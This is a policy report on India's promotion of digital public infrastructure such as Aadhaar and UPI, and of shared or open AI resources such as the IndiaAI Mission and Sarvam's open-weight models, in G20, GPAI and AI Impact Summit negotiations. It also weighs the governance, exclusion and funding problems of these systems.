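# India's advocacy for digital public infrastructure and open AI in multilateral forums

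## India's digital public infrastructure and the case for copying it

India runs the world's largest biometric identity system and its busiest instant-payment network. Since 2023, when it held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, it has urged other governments to build such systems the same way, under the name digital public infrastructure (DPI). Indian officials have since extended the argument to artificial intelligence, saying that countries should share models, datasets and computing power in a similar spirit. How far the comparison holds depends on what the original systems are, who controls them, and how they have affected the people who have to use them.

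### Infrastructure and open code

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) means shared digital systems, such as identity or payments, that use open standards and that public and private bodies use to deliver services to a whole society. The G20's leaders adopted a similar definition in New Delhi in 2023. An open standard lets outsiders connect to a system without obliging the operator to publish the code.

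Digital public goods are open-source software, open data, open AI models, open standards and open content that meet privacy and do-no-harm conditions and serve development goals. Anyone can copy and use them.

Some systems are digital public infrastructure but not digital public goods, and others are the reverse. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) lets any Indian bank or payment app send money instantly to any other, so it is clearly infrastructure, but its operator, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), keeps the core software closed. Dilip Asbe, NPCI's chief executive, told Kawale in *The UPI of 2016 and today are completely different*, a 2025 interview, that the company was "keen now on open sourcing some of our own software", and gave a blockchain tool as an example. Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number and the central system that checks it, is also infrastructure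 with closed code. StoryWeaver, a library of openly licensed children's stories from the Indian charity Pratham Books, is a digital public good but not infrastructure. MOSIP, an open-source identity platform, is a digital public good that also became part of the Philippines' infrastructure when the country ran its national ID on it.

Indian usage blurs these distinctions. NPCI's *UPI is world’s digital public good will aid others build their versions* (2023), a press article on the company's own website, wrongly calls UPI a digital public good in its headline. The confusion arises partly because "public good" also has an older, looser meaning. When India's finance minister called digital payments a public good, the argument was that people should be able to use them for free, which has nothing to do with software licences.

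India Stack is the collective name for Aadhaar, UPI, DigiLocker (a government wallet for official documents) and related systems that India offers as a model abroad.

### How an Aadhaar check works

The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which Parliament made a statutory body in 2016, issues each resident a 12-digit number after recording fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph. It also owns and runs the central database.

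At a shop that sells subsidised grain, the customer gives their Aadhaar number and presses a finger on a reader. The device encrypts the number and fingerprint together so that the shopkeeper cannot read them. It sends them to UIDAI through the state food department, which has permission to request checks, and a licensed network operator. UIDAI compares the new print with the one in the single record under that number. It answers yes or no, with an error code for a no, and the stored print stays in the database.

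A bank opening an account can, with the customer's consent, get their name, address, date of birth, gender and photograph from UIDAI instead of collecting paper documents. The customer can use a one-time code sent to their phone instead of a fingerprint scan.

A successful Aadhaar fingerprint check confirms that the person is the one enrolled under that number, but not that they are entitled to the grain or that the shopkeeper gives them all of it.

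### How a 500-rupee payment travels

Suppose a customer who banks with State Bank of India and uses the PhonePe app pays 500 rupees to a shopkeeper who banks with HDFC Bank and uses Google Pay. Neither app is a bank, and each connects to the network through a partner bank.

1. The customer scans the shop's QR code, which contains the shopkeeper's UPI address, types in 500 and enters a PIN. The phone encrypts the PIN so that PhonePe cannot read it.
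2. PhonePe, through its partner bank, sends the instruction to NPCI's central switch.
3. The switch asks Google Pay's partner bank which account stands behind the shopkeeper's address.
4. The switch tells State Bank of India to take out 500 rupees. The bank checks the PIN and the balance, debits the account and confirms.
5. The switch tells HDFC Bank to add 500 rupees to the shopkeeper's account, and HDFC Bank confirms.
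6. The switch notifies both apps, and both phones show the payment as complete.

Asbe puts the total at "about 10 hops" per payment, roughly the number of these messages and their replies. The process takes seconds. The banks settle with each other later, when NPCI calculates the net amount each owes the others and settles it through their accounts at the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank.

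Banks founded NPCI as a non-profit at the initiative of the Reserve Bank and the banks' own association, according to The India Forum's *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* (2026). Its shareholders are now 65 banks and financial technology firms, and state-owned banks have always held the majority. The Reserve Bank authorises it to run payment systems under a 2007 act.

### India's case

The official argument is that a country should build shared digital systems once and open them to everyone on the same terms. Private companies would then compete in the services on top, at low cost because none of them had to build the systems, and the country would keep control of the part that everyone depends on. Rai, a former national auditor, gives a sympathetic version in *The G20 and India’s Digital Public Infrastructure*, arguing that shared systems cut transaction costs, encouraged innovation and competition,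 and delivered gains that would otherwise have taken years. Asbe makes the commercial point that a start-up selling insurance or credit can reach some 450 million UPI users without first spending heavily to find them.

The case for copying India's digital public infrastructure is very strong on scale. Aadhaar has reached nearly 1.4 billion enrolments, a figure that even critics such as Rajkotwala and Jadhav (2026) repeat in *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home*. PIB's *UPI* (2026), a government press office factsheet, lists 741 banks on the payment network in July 2026, up from 21 at the pilot in 2016. In November 2026 UPI carried 24.72 billion payments worth 31.13 trillion rupees, or around 824 million payments a day, according to NPCI data in IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026).

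Most of these payments are small. According to the Reserve Bank's report on the first half of 2026, covered in IANS's *UPI accounts for 86.7 pc of India's payment transaction volumes* (2026), UPI accounted for 86.7% of all payments by number and 9.6% by value. The average UPI payment was 1,297 rupees. UPI has taken over everyday buying and selling, while large transfers still go through older bank systems.

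The low-cost claim needs qualifying. Indian law has set the merchant fee on UPI payments at zero since January 2020 (PIB), but *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee* (Mondal, 2026) cites industry estimates that running the network costs about 200 billion rupees a year, most of it borne by banks and payment companies. Spread over the 241.6 billion payments made in the year to March 2026, that is about 0.83 rupees each, which is cheap. But a parliamentary committee found that the government's subsidy covered only about 11% of operating costs, and warned that the gap would hold back spending on security and on smaller towns.

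So NPCI announced a fee in September 2026 of 0.4% on payments to merchants above 2,000 rupees, capped at 300 rupees. The government expected it to apply to fewer than 4% of payments but perhaps 20% of their total value. The fee was due to start on 15 October, but two days earlier, after opposition parties had called it a tax, NPCI postponed it to an unspecified date after Diwali (IANS, *NPCI defers UPI MDR rollout until after Diwali, fintech stocks rebound*, 2026). On 1 December 2026 the Punjabi-language newspaper Punjabi Jagran was still asking in a headline when it would begin. A government copying the model would inherit this problem too. In Webindia123's *Sustainable funding models needed to support India's digital public infrastructure*, Kunal Walia of the consultancy Dalberg recalls that philanthropy, technical assistance and public money supported much of India's early work, and asks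 who will pay for the upkeep.

Payment apps do compete on this infrastructure, but two of them dominate. NPCI approved a record 20 new firms in 2024, yet PhonePe and Google Pay together still handled close to 80% of payments in May 2026, down from 86% two years earlier, according to Outlook Business' *PhonePe Google Pay combined UPI market share drops below 80*. NPCI had planned to cap each app's share at 30% by the end of 2024, but extended the deadline by two years. At least one of the two must be well over that cap. American involvement also qualifies the claim of national control. India controls the switch, but Walmart backs PhonePe and Alphabet owns Google Pay.

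### What India exports

India had signed cooperation agreements on India Stack and DPI with 24 countries by February 2026, according to an official factsheet summarised in IANS's *India emerges as global leader in Digital Public Infrastructure, promotes inclusive growth* (2026). These memoranda of understanding commit two governments to work together on identity, payments or data exchange, but a country can sign one without ever deploying a system.

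The list of countries with working UPI links is separate and shorter. PIB counts 11 foreign countries: Bhutan, Nepal, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, France, Sri Lanka, Mauritius, Qatar, Cambodia, Greece and the Maldives. Its factsheet describes UPI as "accepted" in all 11, but the services it details are more limited. The links with Greece and the Maldives, which opened in June and July 2026, carry remittances, or money people send home from abroad. Elsewhere, the usual service lets Indian visitors pay shops by scanning a code. Mathrubhumi has since reported that Indian travellers can also pay merchants in Uzbekistan, which would bring the total to 12.

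These links are useful to travellers and migrant workers. They are weak evidence that other countries have adopted India's design, because the official count covers payments to and from India. Domestic payments in another country over a copy of UPI would be much better evidence, but the count does not measure them. Asbe lists "the global stack" as a line of business separate from cross-border payments and remittances, and in 2025 said four or five more countries were exploring it.

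Countries that copy India's digital identity system mostly use MOSIP, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform. Ethiopia, Morocco and the Philippines have built on it. A team at the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore started MOSIP in 2018 with philanthropic money, whereas UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar numbers in 2010. MOSIP is modelled on Aadhaar, but its code is separate. Rajkotwala and Jadhav therefore make a common error when they write that a foreign government can build its own biometric database on the open-source platform underlying Aadhaar.

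A government that adopts MOSIP gets software it can inspect, change and run on its own machines, without depending on UIDAI. But the code already proven on 1.4 billion people is Aadhaar's, which UIDAI has not released.

### Who answers for the payment system

Rajkotwala and Jadhav base their criticism on the fact that no Indian statute defines DPI. Aadhaar has an act of Parliament and a statutory authority behind it, but UPI and Digi Yatra, a facial recognition system for checking in airport passengers, do not. Non-profit companies run both systems with the state's endorsement and claim to fall outside the Right to Information Act, which lets Indians demand documents from public bodies.

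Digi Yatra shows that an app can reach millions of people before anyone has to check the official description of it. The government maintained that passengers' data stayed on their phones and went only to the airports. In 2024, technical reporting alleged that the original app was also sending data to cloud servers associated with the private vendor that had built it. India's 2023 data protection act requires impact assessments and audits only from organisations that the government has designated as "significant", and running a system for a whole population does not automatically give an operator that designation.

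NPCI's position is more unusual because it both sets the rules for UPI and competes under them. NPCI's *Abridged Minutes of UPI and Services Steering Committee Meeting, 27th Jun’25* (2025) shows the committee dealing with transaction limits and with admitting and monitoring outside apps. NPCI also has its own app, BHIM, which competes with them. A committee that the finance ministry commissioned in 2016 recommended a clear separation between running the infrastructure and regulating it. Asbe answers the charge of conflict by saying that BHIM exists as "a sovereign alternative" rather than to win the market, and that NPCI moved it into a separate company to keep it at arm's length. However, NPCI's *Form MGT 7*, a company filing for 2024–25, lists that company as a wholly owned subsidiary.

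Market figures suggest that NPCI has not abused its position so far. The market share of its own app, BHIM, grew fivefold in two years but reached only 1%. *Indian payment firms oppose UPI one click checkout plan*, in The Paypers, reports that payment firms raised nearly the opposite concern in July 2026, objecting that a new NPCI checkout scheme would favour the big apps by tying customers to whichever app they had set up first.

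The merchant fee better illustrates the power involved. While Parliament was considering the bill that would allow charges, the finance ministry said that a committee headed by NPCI would decide on them, according to ThePrint. Under the scheme that followed, 40% of each fee goes to the customer's bank, 30% to the payment gateway and 20% to the app, according to The Hitavada's *MDR on UPI transactions deferred No new date announced* (2026). The banks that own NPCI therefore stand to receive the largest share, and BHIM would presumably receive the app's 20% when customers use it. None of this is improper in itself, but citizens might want to see the papers behind such a decision, and NPCI maintains that it need not show them.

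That claim has some legal support. In 2019 India's Central Information Commission ruled that NPCI was not a public authority, because the government holds no shares in it, appoints no directors and does not manage its daily work. The India Forum article calls the ruling poorly reasoned. State-owned banks hold most of NPCI's shares, the finance minister at the time told Parliament that it would be a public sector corporation, and the government set aside 87.3 billion rupees between 2021 and 2025 to make up for the missing merchant fees. The article's position seems stronger. It is hard to present a system abroad as public infrastructure while arguing in court at home that its operator is not part of the state.

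UPI operates within the law. The Reserve Bank supervises NPCI, the company that runs UPI, and can revoke its authorisation, but Indians have no direct claim on the company. This is a serious but manageable concern for a government thinking of copying UPI. The technology does not prevent that government from first passing a law, naming the operator, and barring the body that sets the rules from offering its own payment app.

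### The Jharkhand ration trial

The other main objection is that the identity check turns some people away. The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India, which began requiring a fingerprint check at ration shops in 2016. These shops are part of the public distribution system, which sells subsidised grain to about 800 million people nationwide. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, used the rollout as an experiment. Of 132 sub-districts, 87 were randomly chosen to get the new requirement early, and the other 45 carried on without it until May 2017, so the difference between the two groups could fairly be attributed to the check. The researchers surveyed households in early 2017.

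The fingerprint check did not reduce theft. About 20% of the grain went missing between the government and households in areas without the check, and the share was about the same in areas with it. The survey makes the reason fairly clear. At most 3% of ration cards were fake, and most of the loss came from dealers who handed over less than the full ration or recorded sales that never happened. A fingerprint check doesn't stop a dealer from handing over too little grain. The check did harm customers. According to the 2020 working paper version of the study, those who had not already registered an ID lost 10% of their benefits.

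In July 2017 the state began subtracting the grain each dealer should have had left from the next delivery, a policy it called reconciliation. Officials could calculate this amount because the machines now recorded every sale. On paper, the average dealer in the early areas was holding more than 7.7 tonnes, about a month's supply, but much of that grain was no longer there. Deliveries to those areas fell by about 38%, some dealers told customers there was nothing to hand out, and in the first month an extra 1.6 million people received no grain. The state dropped the policy within four months and brought it back in August 2018.

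Muralidharan and his co-authors conclude that corruption fell but that the reforms did substantial harm, with between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries losing access to their benefits at some point. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, Drèze and his colleagues call this summary misleading. They point out that the randomised part of the study found "pain without gain", as did their own survey of 890 households. Theft fell only with reconciliation, which reached every area at once, so the researchers could judge its effect only by comparing before and after. Drèze and his colleagues see this fall as a one-off recovery of grain that dealers had stolen earlier, and 49% of the grain the state held back came out of households' rations.

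The researchers who ran the study argue that fingerprint checks produced the records that made reconciliation possible, and that reconciliation might have cut theft without hurting customers if dealers had not been charged for old stock. Drèze and colleagues call that speculative. In its own defence, the state government listed the cancellation of "fake" ration cards, those without a link to Aadhaar, among its achievements of 2017. But according to the trial's household data, most of the cancelled cards belonged to real people, who tended to be poorer and less educated than other cardholders. The Aadhaar Act requires that people who have not yet received a number be given another way to prove their identity, but this does not help those who have a number and whose worn fingertips the machine cannot read.

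The two camps agree about the fingerprint check by itself, and the result is bad for Aadhaar as a tool against food theft. They disagree about the sales records, and the argument Drèze and colleagues make here bears directly on copying the model. They say reconciliation needs complete records of who received what but not a central biometric database, and they think smart cards would have produced the same records more reliably.

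## What India opens in AI, and whether the model carries over

Indian officials argue that governments should share the computing power, datasets and models needed for AI, most of which a few companies control. They compare these resources to the shared base behind India's identity checks and payments, which they say became cheap and widely used because everyone could build on that base.

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, makes this case in the foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). He calls Aadhaar, UPI and DigiLocker a "globally replicable model", then presents the concentration of AI resources as the problem that public investment should solve. Prime Minister Narendra Modi made his points in much the same order at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Leaders’ Plenary* (2026), he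 credited UPI with narrowing the digital divide, listed the processors and datasets India had made available, and called AI "a shared resource for the welfare of all mankind".

The Guidelines also make a more modest argument, that countries can use DPI to deliver AI. A government that already has an identity database and a payment network can build AI services on them, which is cheaper than starting with neither. This is plausible, but it doesn't affect whether anyone should publish a model.

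The Guidelines contain no recommendation on open-weight or open-source models. The drafting committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, proposed that India regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology, and saw no need yet for a separate AI law. Its action plan mentions expanding access to "data, compute and models" without specifying the terms. India's preference for openness appears instead in its spending, speeches and procurement. Mittal (2026), in *Outlooks on Open-Source Innovation at the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, traces three decades of government policies that favour open-source software over proprietary products.

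### What the IndiaAI Mission offers

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, and the largest item is computing. Private companies supply graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training, and the government subsidises the rent. Startups and researchers pay about 65 rupees an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

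The scheme had 38,231 GPUs by August 2025. Modi promised 24,000 more within six months of the February 2026 summit, but about two weeks before that deadline, Sahdev still put the total at "more than 38,000".

It is harder to tell how much anyone uses the chips. In July 2026 the IT minister told Parliament that the Mission had approved 9.3 million GPU hours for 237 projects, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Running day and night, 38,000 chips would use that up in about ten days. Either the figure leaves out some big allocations, such as those for training language models, or many of the chips have spent little time on the Mission's work. The second possibility would fit with Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), which counts 14 successful bidders.

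AIKosh, the Mission's national repository of datasets and AI models, grew from 1,500 datasets and 217 models in August 2025 to more than 9,500 datasets and 273 models by February 2026, according to PIB. Mittal calls AIKosh an open repository, but the Guidelines describe "permission-based access", under which contributors keep control over how others use their data. A dataset listed on AIKosh is therefore not necessarily open, and users have to check the terms of each item.

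Bhashini, the government's language platform, is probably the nearest thing in Indian AI to UPI. It gives developers translation and speech tools for Indian languages, and the data for building them, in one place. Some of its models are open and others are proprietary. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, calls it "open DPI" in IANS's *BHASHINI's open DPI can transform digital access for millions across South Asia* (2026). As with UPI, "open" here means that others can connect to the service, even though some of its software is closed. In June 2026 Bhashini signed an agreement with Kathmandu University to build Nepali datasets, speech recognition and machine translation.

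The Mission also backs companies that train their own models. By July 2026 it had selected 20 proposals, 12 for large language models and eight for small ones. They include Sarvam AI's text models, a speech model from Gnani.AI and multilingual models from BharatGen. Another company, Chariot Artificial Intelligence, launched its Chariot-1 models in November, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

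This support is partly an investment. Under the Guidelines, the first four startups would get help with up to 25% of their computing costs, with 40% of that help given as grants and 60% in exchange for equity. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the government was set to acquire 1–2% of Sarvam this way, in a funding round that valued the company at $1.5 billion. Unlike the non-profit NPCI, Sarvam is a private company with outside investors, and these terms do not oblige it to publish what it builds.

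### How open is Sarvam 105B?

Sarvam, however, released two language models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 6 March 2026, according to Open Source For You (2026). The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the work, and Sarvam calls both models open source.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it learns in training. For a model to be open source, its developers must also release enough code and information about the data for others to study, change and rebuild it, though people disagree about how much is enough. The label can matter legally because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties.

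The best-known test comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. According to *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026), the OSI's definition for AI requires the weights, the training scripts and detailed information about the training data, but not the data itself. The larger Sarvam model compares as follows, based on Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*.

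| Component | Public for Sarvam 105B? | Required by the OSI? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, on AIKosh and the model-sharing site Hugging Face | Yes |
| Training code | No, only a description of the method | Yes |
| Detailed account of the training data | No, only broad categories | Yes |
| Training data | No | No |

Sarvam has also published sample code for running the model and the questions it used to test the model in Indian languages. It says the training data totals 12 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and covers code, the web, mathematics, specialist knowledge and several languages, with a large amount of synthetic material. It doesn't list the sources or give the proportions. Sarvam 105B therefore fails the OSI test on two counts and is accurately described as "open-weight".

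The Digital Public Goods Standard is stricter. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which maintains it, requires developers of AI systems to release their full training data under a public licence and to make safety a priority in development (Gimpel and Taneja 2026). Sarvam did safety training, with examples of risks specific to India, but it clearly fails the data requirement. Gimpel and Taneja, who both work for the Alliance, accept that the rule may be easier to meet for small models built for one task. A general-purpose model can hardly meet it, because a company can't put an open licence on web pages that belong to other people.

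A ministry in another country can run Sarvam 105B on its own machines and adapt it to a local language without paying Sarvam. But these failures prevent it from rebuilding the model or checking the training data for errors, bias or private information.

### Where the comparison with UPI breaks down

Even if AI models were just like UPI, UPI's success would not be a reason to publish their weights. UPI's core software was closed, and it succeeded because every bank and app could connect to it on common terms. A government could follow that example by running one closed national model and letting every company use it. The DPI argument supports shared access, but India needs a different argument for open weights.

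Computing power fits the digital public infrastructure model worst. While one startup uses a GPU, nobody else can, so sharing computing power means rationing and subsidising it. A UPI payment costs less than a rupee to process and takes nothing away from other users, but an hour on a single GPU costs 65 rupees even after the subsidy.

Sahdev adds that chips become outdated within a few years and that the price of computing falls anyway, so public money mostly buys a country a head start. He is right about the chips, but his conclusion needs qualifying because, as Sarvam points out, developers of leading models use far more computing with each generation. A country that waits for prices to fall will be able to afford only last year's models.

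AI models are like payment protocols in that copying them costs almost nothing. But the original model costs a great deal to make, and it doesn't improve when more people download it, whereas UPI became more useful with each bank that joined. Models also age quickly, as Sarvam's own results show. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Sarvam 105B scored 45%, against 66.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which was already about nine months old. Sarvam 105B did beat Claude Sonnet 4 at mathematics and web searching. But Sarvam describes the larger models in its comparison as previous-generation, and the leading companies had released newer ones by then.

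In *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026), the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave the two models scores of 18 and 12 on its general index. Sarvam's earlier model, adapted from one by the French firm Mistral, scored 8. This is real progress for a small company, but each new generation of models needs new funding.

Datasets fit the comparison best. A good collection of recorded Santali speech, for example, can train any number of models without wearing out, and companies have little commercial reason to pay for it. India has 22 scheduled languages, the ones its constitution lists, and hundreds of others. Sahdev's case for spending more on data is convincing for this reason, and the Nepali agreement suggests that India can also usefully share language data abroad. Yet the biggest share of the Mission's budget subsidizes computing, the part of AI that least resembles UPI. These subsidies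 take over 40% of the budget, according to an analysis Sahdev cites by Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, a policy think tank.

### Who gains from open release

Chandrasekhar and Ávila, both long-standing advocates of open technology, object to India's approach. They welcome open models but deny that openness creates a commons. In a commons, the people who produce a resource have a say in how others use it, and some of the value comes back to them. An open licence guarantees neither. It lets anyone copy the work, and the companies best placed to profit from a free copy are those that already own data centres and popular applications. Volunteers and poorer countries would then supply code, text and speech for free and pay for the services built with them.

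Chandrasekhar and Ávila give the example of Wikipedia, whose volunteers write for free. AI companies' crawlers have burdened such sites with so much traffic that the sites have begun charging those companies for a dedicated data feed, although the articles remain free to reuse. They also point to India's 2026–27 budget, which gave foreign cloud companies tax breaks to build data centres in the country. They want public money for maintaining open software, and licences that require users to contribute something in return.

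Some Indian developers share the worry. According to Gimpel and Taneja, Yasha Khandelwal, founder of the startup Tech4Biz, said at the summit that open source had lowered barriers for local developers but still benefited large technology companies disproportionately.

The replies Mittal collects from the summit concern cost and choice. Countries that build on the same datasets, weights and tools don't each have to pay to build everything from scratch. Developers can switch suppliers. Most importantly, a government can take a model someone else paid for and spend its own money adapting it to local needs. Mittal acknowledges that the economics of open-source software apply only partly to AI, because chips and data centres cost so much.

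Some evidence supports local adaptation. Sarvam designed its models to break Indian-language words into fewer tokens, which makes each answer cheaper, particularly in languages such as Odia and Santali that other models handle badly. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of comparisons with other models in a test across 22 languages, but the result deserves some caution because Sarvam wrote the test and another company's AI judged the answers. Mittal cites a survey by India's competition regulator, which found that 76% of Indian startups build their applications on open-source technology.

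In November 2026, Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that rents out access to several companies' models, including Chinese ones, running on computers in India. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) describes an angry reaction from critics, who asked why a company with public support for building Indian models was making money from foreign ones. The government denied any misuse of that support, and Sarvam said the service ran on GPUs it had bought with private money, according to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026). Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions,Where is Its AI Industry?*, consider the critics' questions legitimate but put more of the blame on a policy that backs selected companies without building an industry around them.

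Token Factory weakens part of Chandrasekhar and Ávila's argument. Here a fairly small Indian company is profiting from weights that much richer Chinese companies paid to produce, so the largest firms don't always capture the value of open release. Their objection is much stronger for data. The people whose voices are in a language dataset can't train a competing model, and the companies that can train one owe them nothing under an ordinary open licence. AIKosh's permission system might help because it is less open. But it gives control to whoever contributed the dataset, usually an institution, and the speakers may have no say.

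### Misuse and DeepSeek

The safety objection to open weights is that a developer cannot take them back. A company that offers a model only through its own website can watch for abuse, block users and fix faults. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy and remove the safeguards through further training. Mittal reports that this remained a major concern at the summit, and that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, could make it more serious.

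One of India's two answers is Modi's remark to the summit that "sunlight is the best disinfectant", meaning that outsiders can examine an open system and find its faults. This is partly true, because independent researchers can test an open-weight model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow. But nobody can read a model's billions of weights as a programmer reads code, and finding a fault doesn't repair the copies already in circulation.

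The other answer comes from the Guidelines, which rely on existing laws on fraud, impersonation, obscenity and data protection, voluntary commitments from companies, and testing by India's AI Safety Institute to deal with harm. The committee lists malicious use and loss of control among the risks, and leaves room for new laws as capabilities grow. This approach could work against an Indian company that deploys a model carelessly, but it would do very little about an anonymous user in another country.

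The gap is tolerable for the models India has released so far. GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese open-weight model of similar size, scored 57.6% on the same bug-fixing test, compared with Sarvam's 45%, so someone looking for a model to misuse already had better options. This reasoning will no longer apply if the IndiaAI Mission succeeds and an Indian company builds a leading model. India has no published rule for deciding whether such a model should be released.

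In its response to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose open models drew worldwide attention in 2025, the Indian government has worried more about where users' data goes than about the models themselves. It restricted the DeepSeek services that run on Chinese servers, mainly because users' data would end up there, but did not object to the weights. In closed-door discussions, Mittal writes, policymakers treated the release as a technical asset and as evidence that a country with limited resources could build its own models. They were also interested in distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

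The distinction is sensible, and Token Factory follows it by running Chinese models on Indian machines. Local hosting keeps the data in India, but it doesn't remove biases or hidden flaws in the weights. The government may go further for sensitive work by asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first and avoid foreign companies' most advanced systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

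## What other governments agreed to in the G20, GPAI, the AI Impact Summit and BRICS

Between September 2023 and September 2026, India made its case for DPI and shared AI to other governments in six negotiated texts. Governments agreed to five of them in New Delhi, with India as host. None is a treaty, so how much a government accepted depends mostly on the verbs each text uses.

Diplomats rank these verbs roughly by strength of support. Governments that "endorse" a proposal back it, and those that "welcome" it approve in general terms. Those that "take note of" it only record that someone made it, a common compromise when some governments object or don't want to pay. None of these verbs creates a legal duty.

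### The G20 and the cost of spreading DPI

India used its G20 presidency to seek a common description of DPI, a catalogue of working systems, and help for poorer countries that wanted to build their own. In the New Delhi declaration (2023), G20 leaders welcomed a "voluntary and suggested" framework for building and governing DPI. They also welcomed India's plan to build and maintain the Global Digital Public Infrastructure Repository, an online collection of systems that countries could choose to share. But they only took note of the One Future Alliance, India's proposal to give low- and middle-income countries training, technical assistance and "adequate funding support".

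Money probably explains the difference. India had offered to run the repository itself, so welcoming it cost other governments nothing, whereas somebody would have had to fund the alliance. Yet a poor country arguably needed the alliance more, because a repository can show a ministry what others have built but won't pay for engineers, servers or years of upkeep.

The leaders expressed the most support for DPI in the passage on finance, which isn't surprising because India's record is strongest on payments. They endorsed recommendations for using DPI to bring more people into the financial system, though these were also voluntary and non-binding.

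Leaders agreed on a loose description of DPI. They called it "an evolving concept" and said the systems "can be built" on open standards and open-source software, which makes both optional, so a closed system such as UPI qualifies. The leaders also said DPI should respect human rights, privacy and intellectual property, but they did not assign anyone to check that it does.

In a separate paragraph on AI, G20 leaders reaffirmed the group's 2019 AI principles and agreed to keep discussing international governance. They did not connect AI with DPI. Three months later, at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), India asked governments to share the resources behind AI.

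### GPAI: access without open source

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) had 29 members when its ministers met in New Delhi in December 2023. India was about to become lead chair and planned to use the post to promote "collaborative AI". In their *2023 Ministerial Declaration*, the ministers supported India's intention to promote "equitable access to critical resources for AI research and innovation". They listed computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds (facilities for trying out AI systems).

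The list is close to what the IndiaAI Mission offers at home, but ministers only endorsed an intention to promote access by supporting projects. No member committed to provide any datasets or GPU time. The projects were also for GPAI's own members, which left out most of the developing countries India says it wants to help.

The declaration does not use the words "open source", and the projects had to comply with intellectual property and data protection law. Companies could therefore keep their algorithms closed. Either a subsidised account on a proprietary system or a downloadable model would have met the ministers' description of equitable access.

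In July 2024, with India in the chair, GPAI's ministers returned to New Delhi and committed to an approach to AI that relied on "open solutions and common standards". The declaration (GPAI, 2024) does not define "open solutions", which could equally mean open-weight models, open data or published technical specifications. Ministers did not repeat the previous year's list of computing, datasets and algorithms.

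Most of the 2024 text concerns GPAI's own future. Seven months after promising to strengthen GPAI's "independent and unique identity", ministers combined it with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. India gained an equal say in the combined group, although it is not an OECD member. But the group sets its priorities by consensus, so a single government can block a programme for sharing computing resources.

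### The charter and Maitri

India set the agenda for the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 and made "democratizing AI resources" one of the summit's seven themes. Saurabh Garg, a senior Indian civil servant who had led technology work on Aadhaar, co-chaired the working group on that theme with representatives of Kenya and Egypt.

Garg said at the summit that most countries wanted "agency in AI" as well as access to it, according to a session transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). The group had therefore proposed Maitri, a platform through which countries would share computing, datasets and open-source models. The name is Hindi for friendship and stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Joining would be voluntary, and each country could adopt the parts that suited it.

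Garg wanted Maitri to be a digital public good. Its software and any openly licensed datasets and models on the platform might qualify, but GPU time can't. When the moderator asked whether governments should ration computing or price it differently for public-interest work, Garg said the focus was on "intelligent prioritization". That is still rationing, and Garg did not explain who would decide which country's researchers came first.

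Governments agreed to much less. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) does not mention Maitri. Governments took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, "a voluntary and non-binding framework" for promoting access to basic AI resources while respecting national laws. They also took note of the Global AI Impact Commons, a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. A health ministry might use the platform to learn how another country reads X-rays with AI, but the declaration does not entitle the ministry to the model itself.

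Governments agreed that open-source AI applications, "where appropriate", "can contribute" to making AI systems easier to expand, copy and adapt. An open-source application can still rely on a closed model. For example, a developer can publish all the code of a farming chatbot that sends every question to a closed model in the United States. The declaration does not back the release of model weights. The nearest provision is the one in which governments recognised the development of the Trusted AI Commons, a collection of technical tools, tests and good practice that "all can access and adapt".

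The declaration does not mention DPI, although Modi had praised UPI at the same summit. It refers only to "robust digital infrastructure", which could equally mean cables and data centres.

Other speakers in Garg's session had doubts about the approach. Martin Tisné, founder of the public-interest organisation Current AI, worried that countries would acquire data centres and then leave them mostly unused because they lacked data in their own languages. He also pointed out that much open-source software depends on volunteers working at night, whom almost nobody funds.

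Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, objected to the idea of "AI diffusion" because it sounded like trickle-down economics, in which a few people acquire the capacity and everyone else waits for the benefits. Dhar was mainly criticising technology companies' investment announcements, but the objection also applies to a charter for "democratic diffusion" if no government funds it, and the summit declaration contains no funding pledges.

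Shikoh Gitau, a Kenyan technology entrepreneur, estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year for training and research, of which it had about 125,000, or 5%. She said that with that figure she could come to India and ask how many hours it would give.

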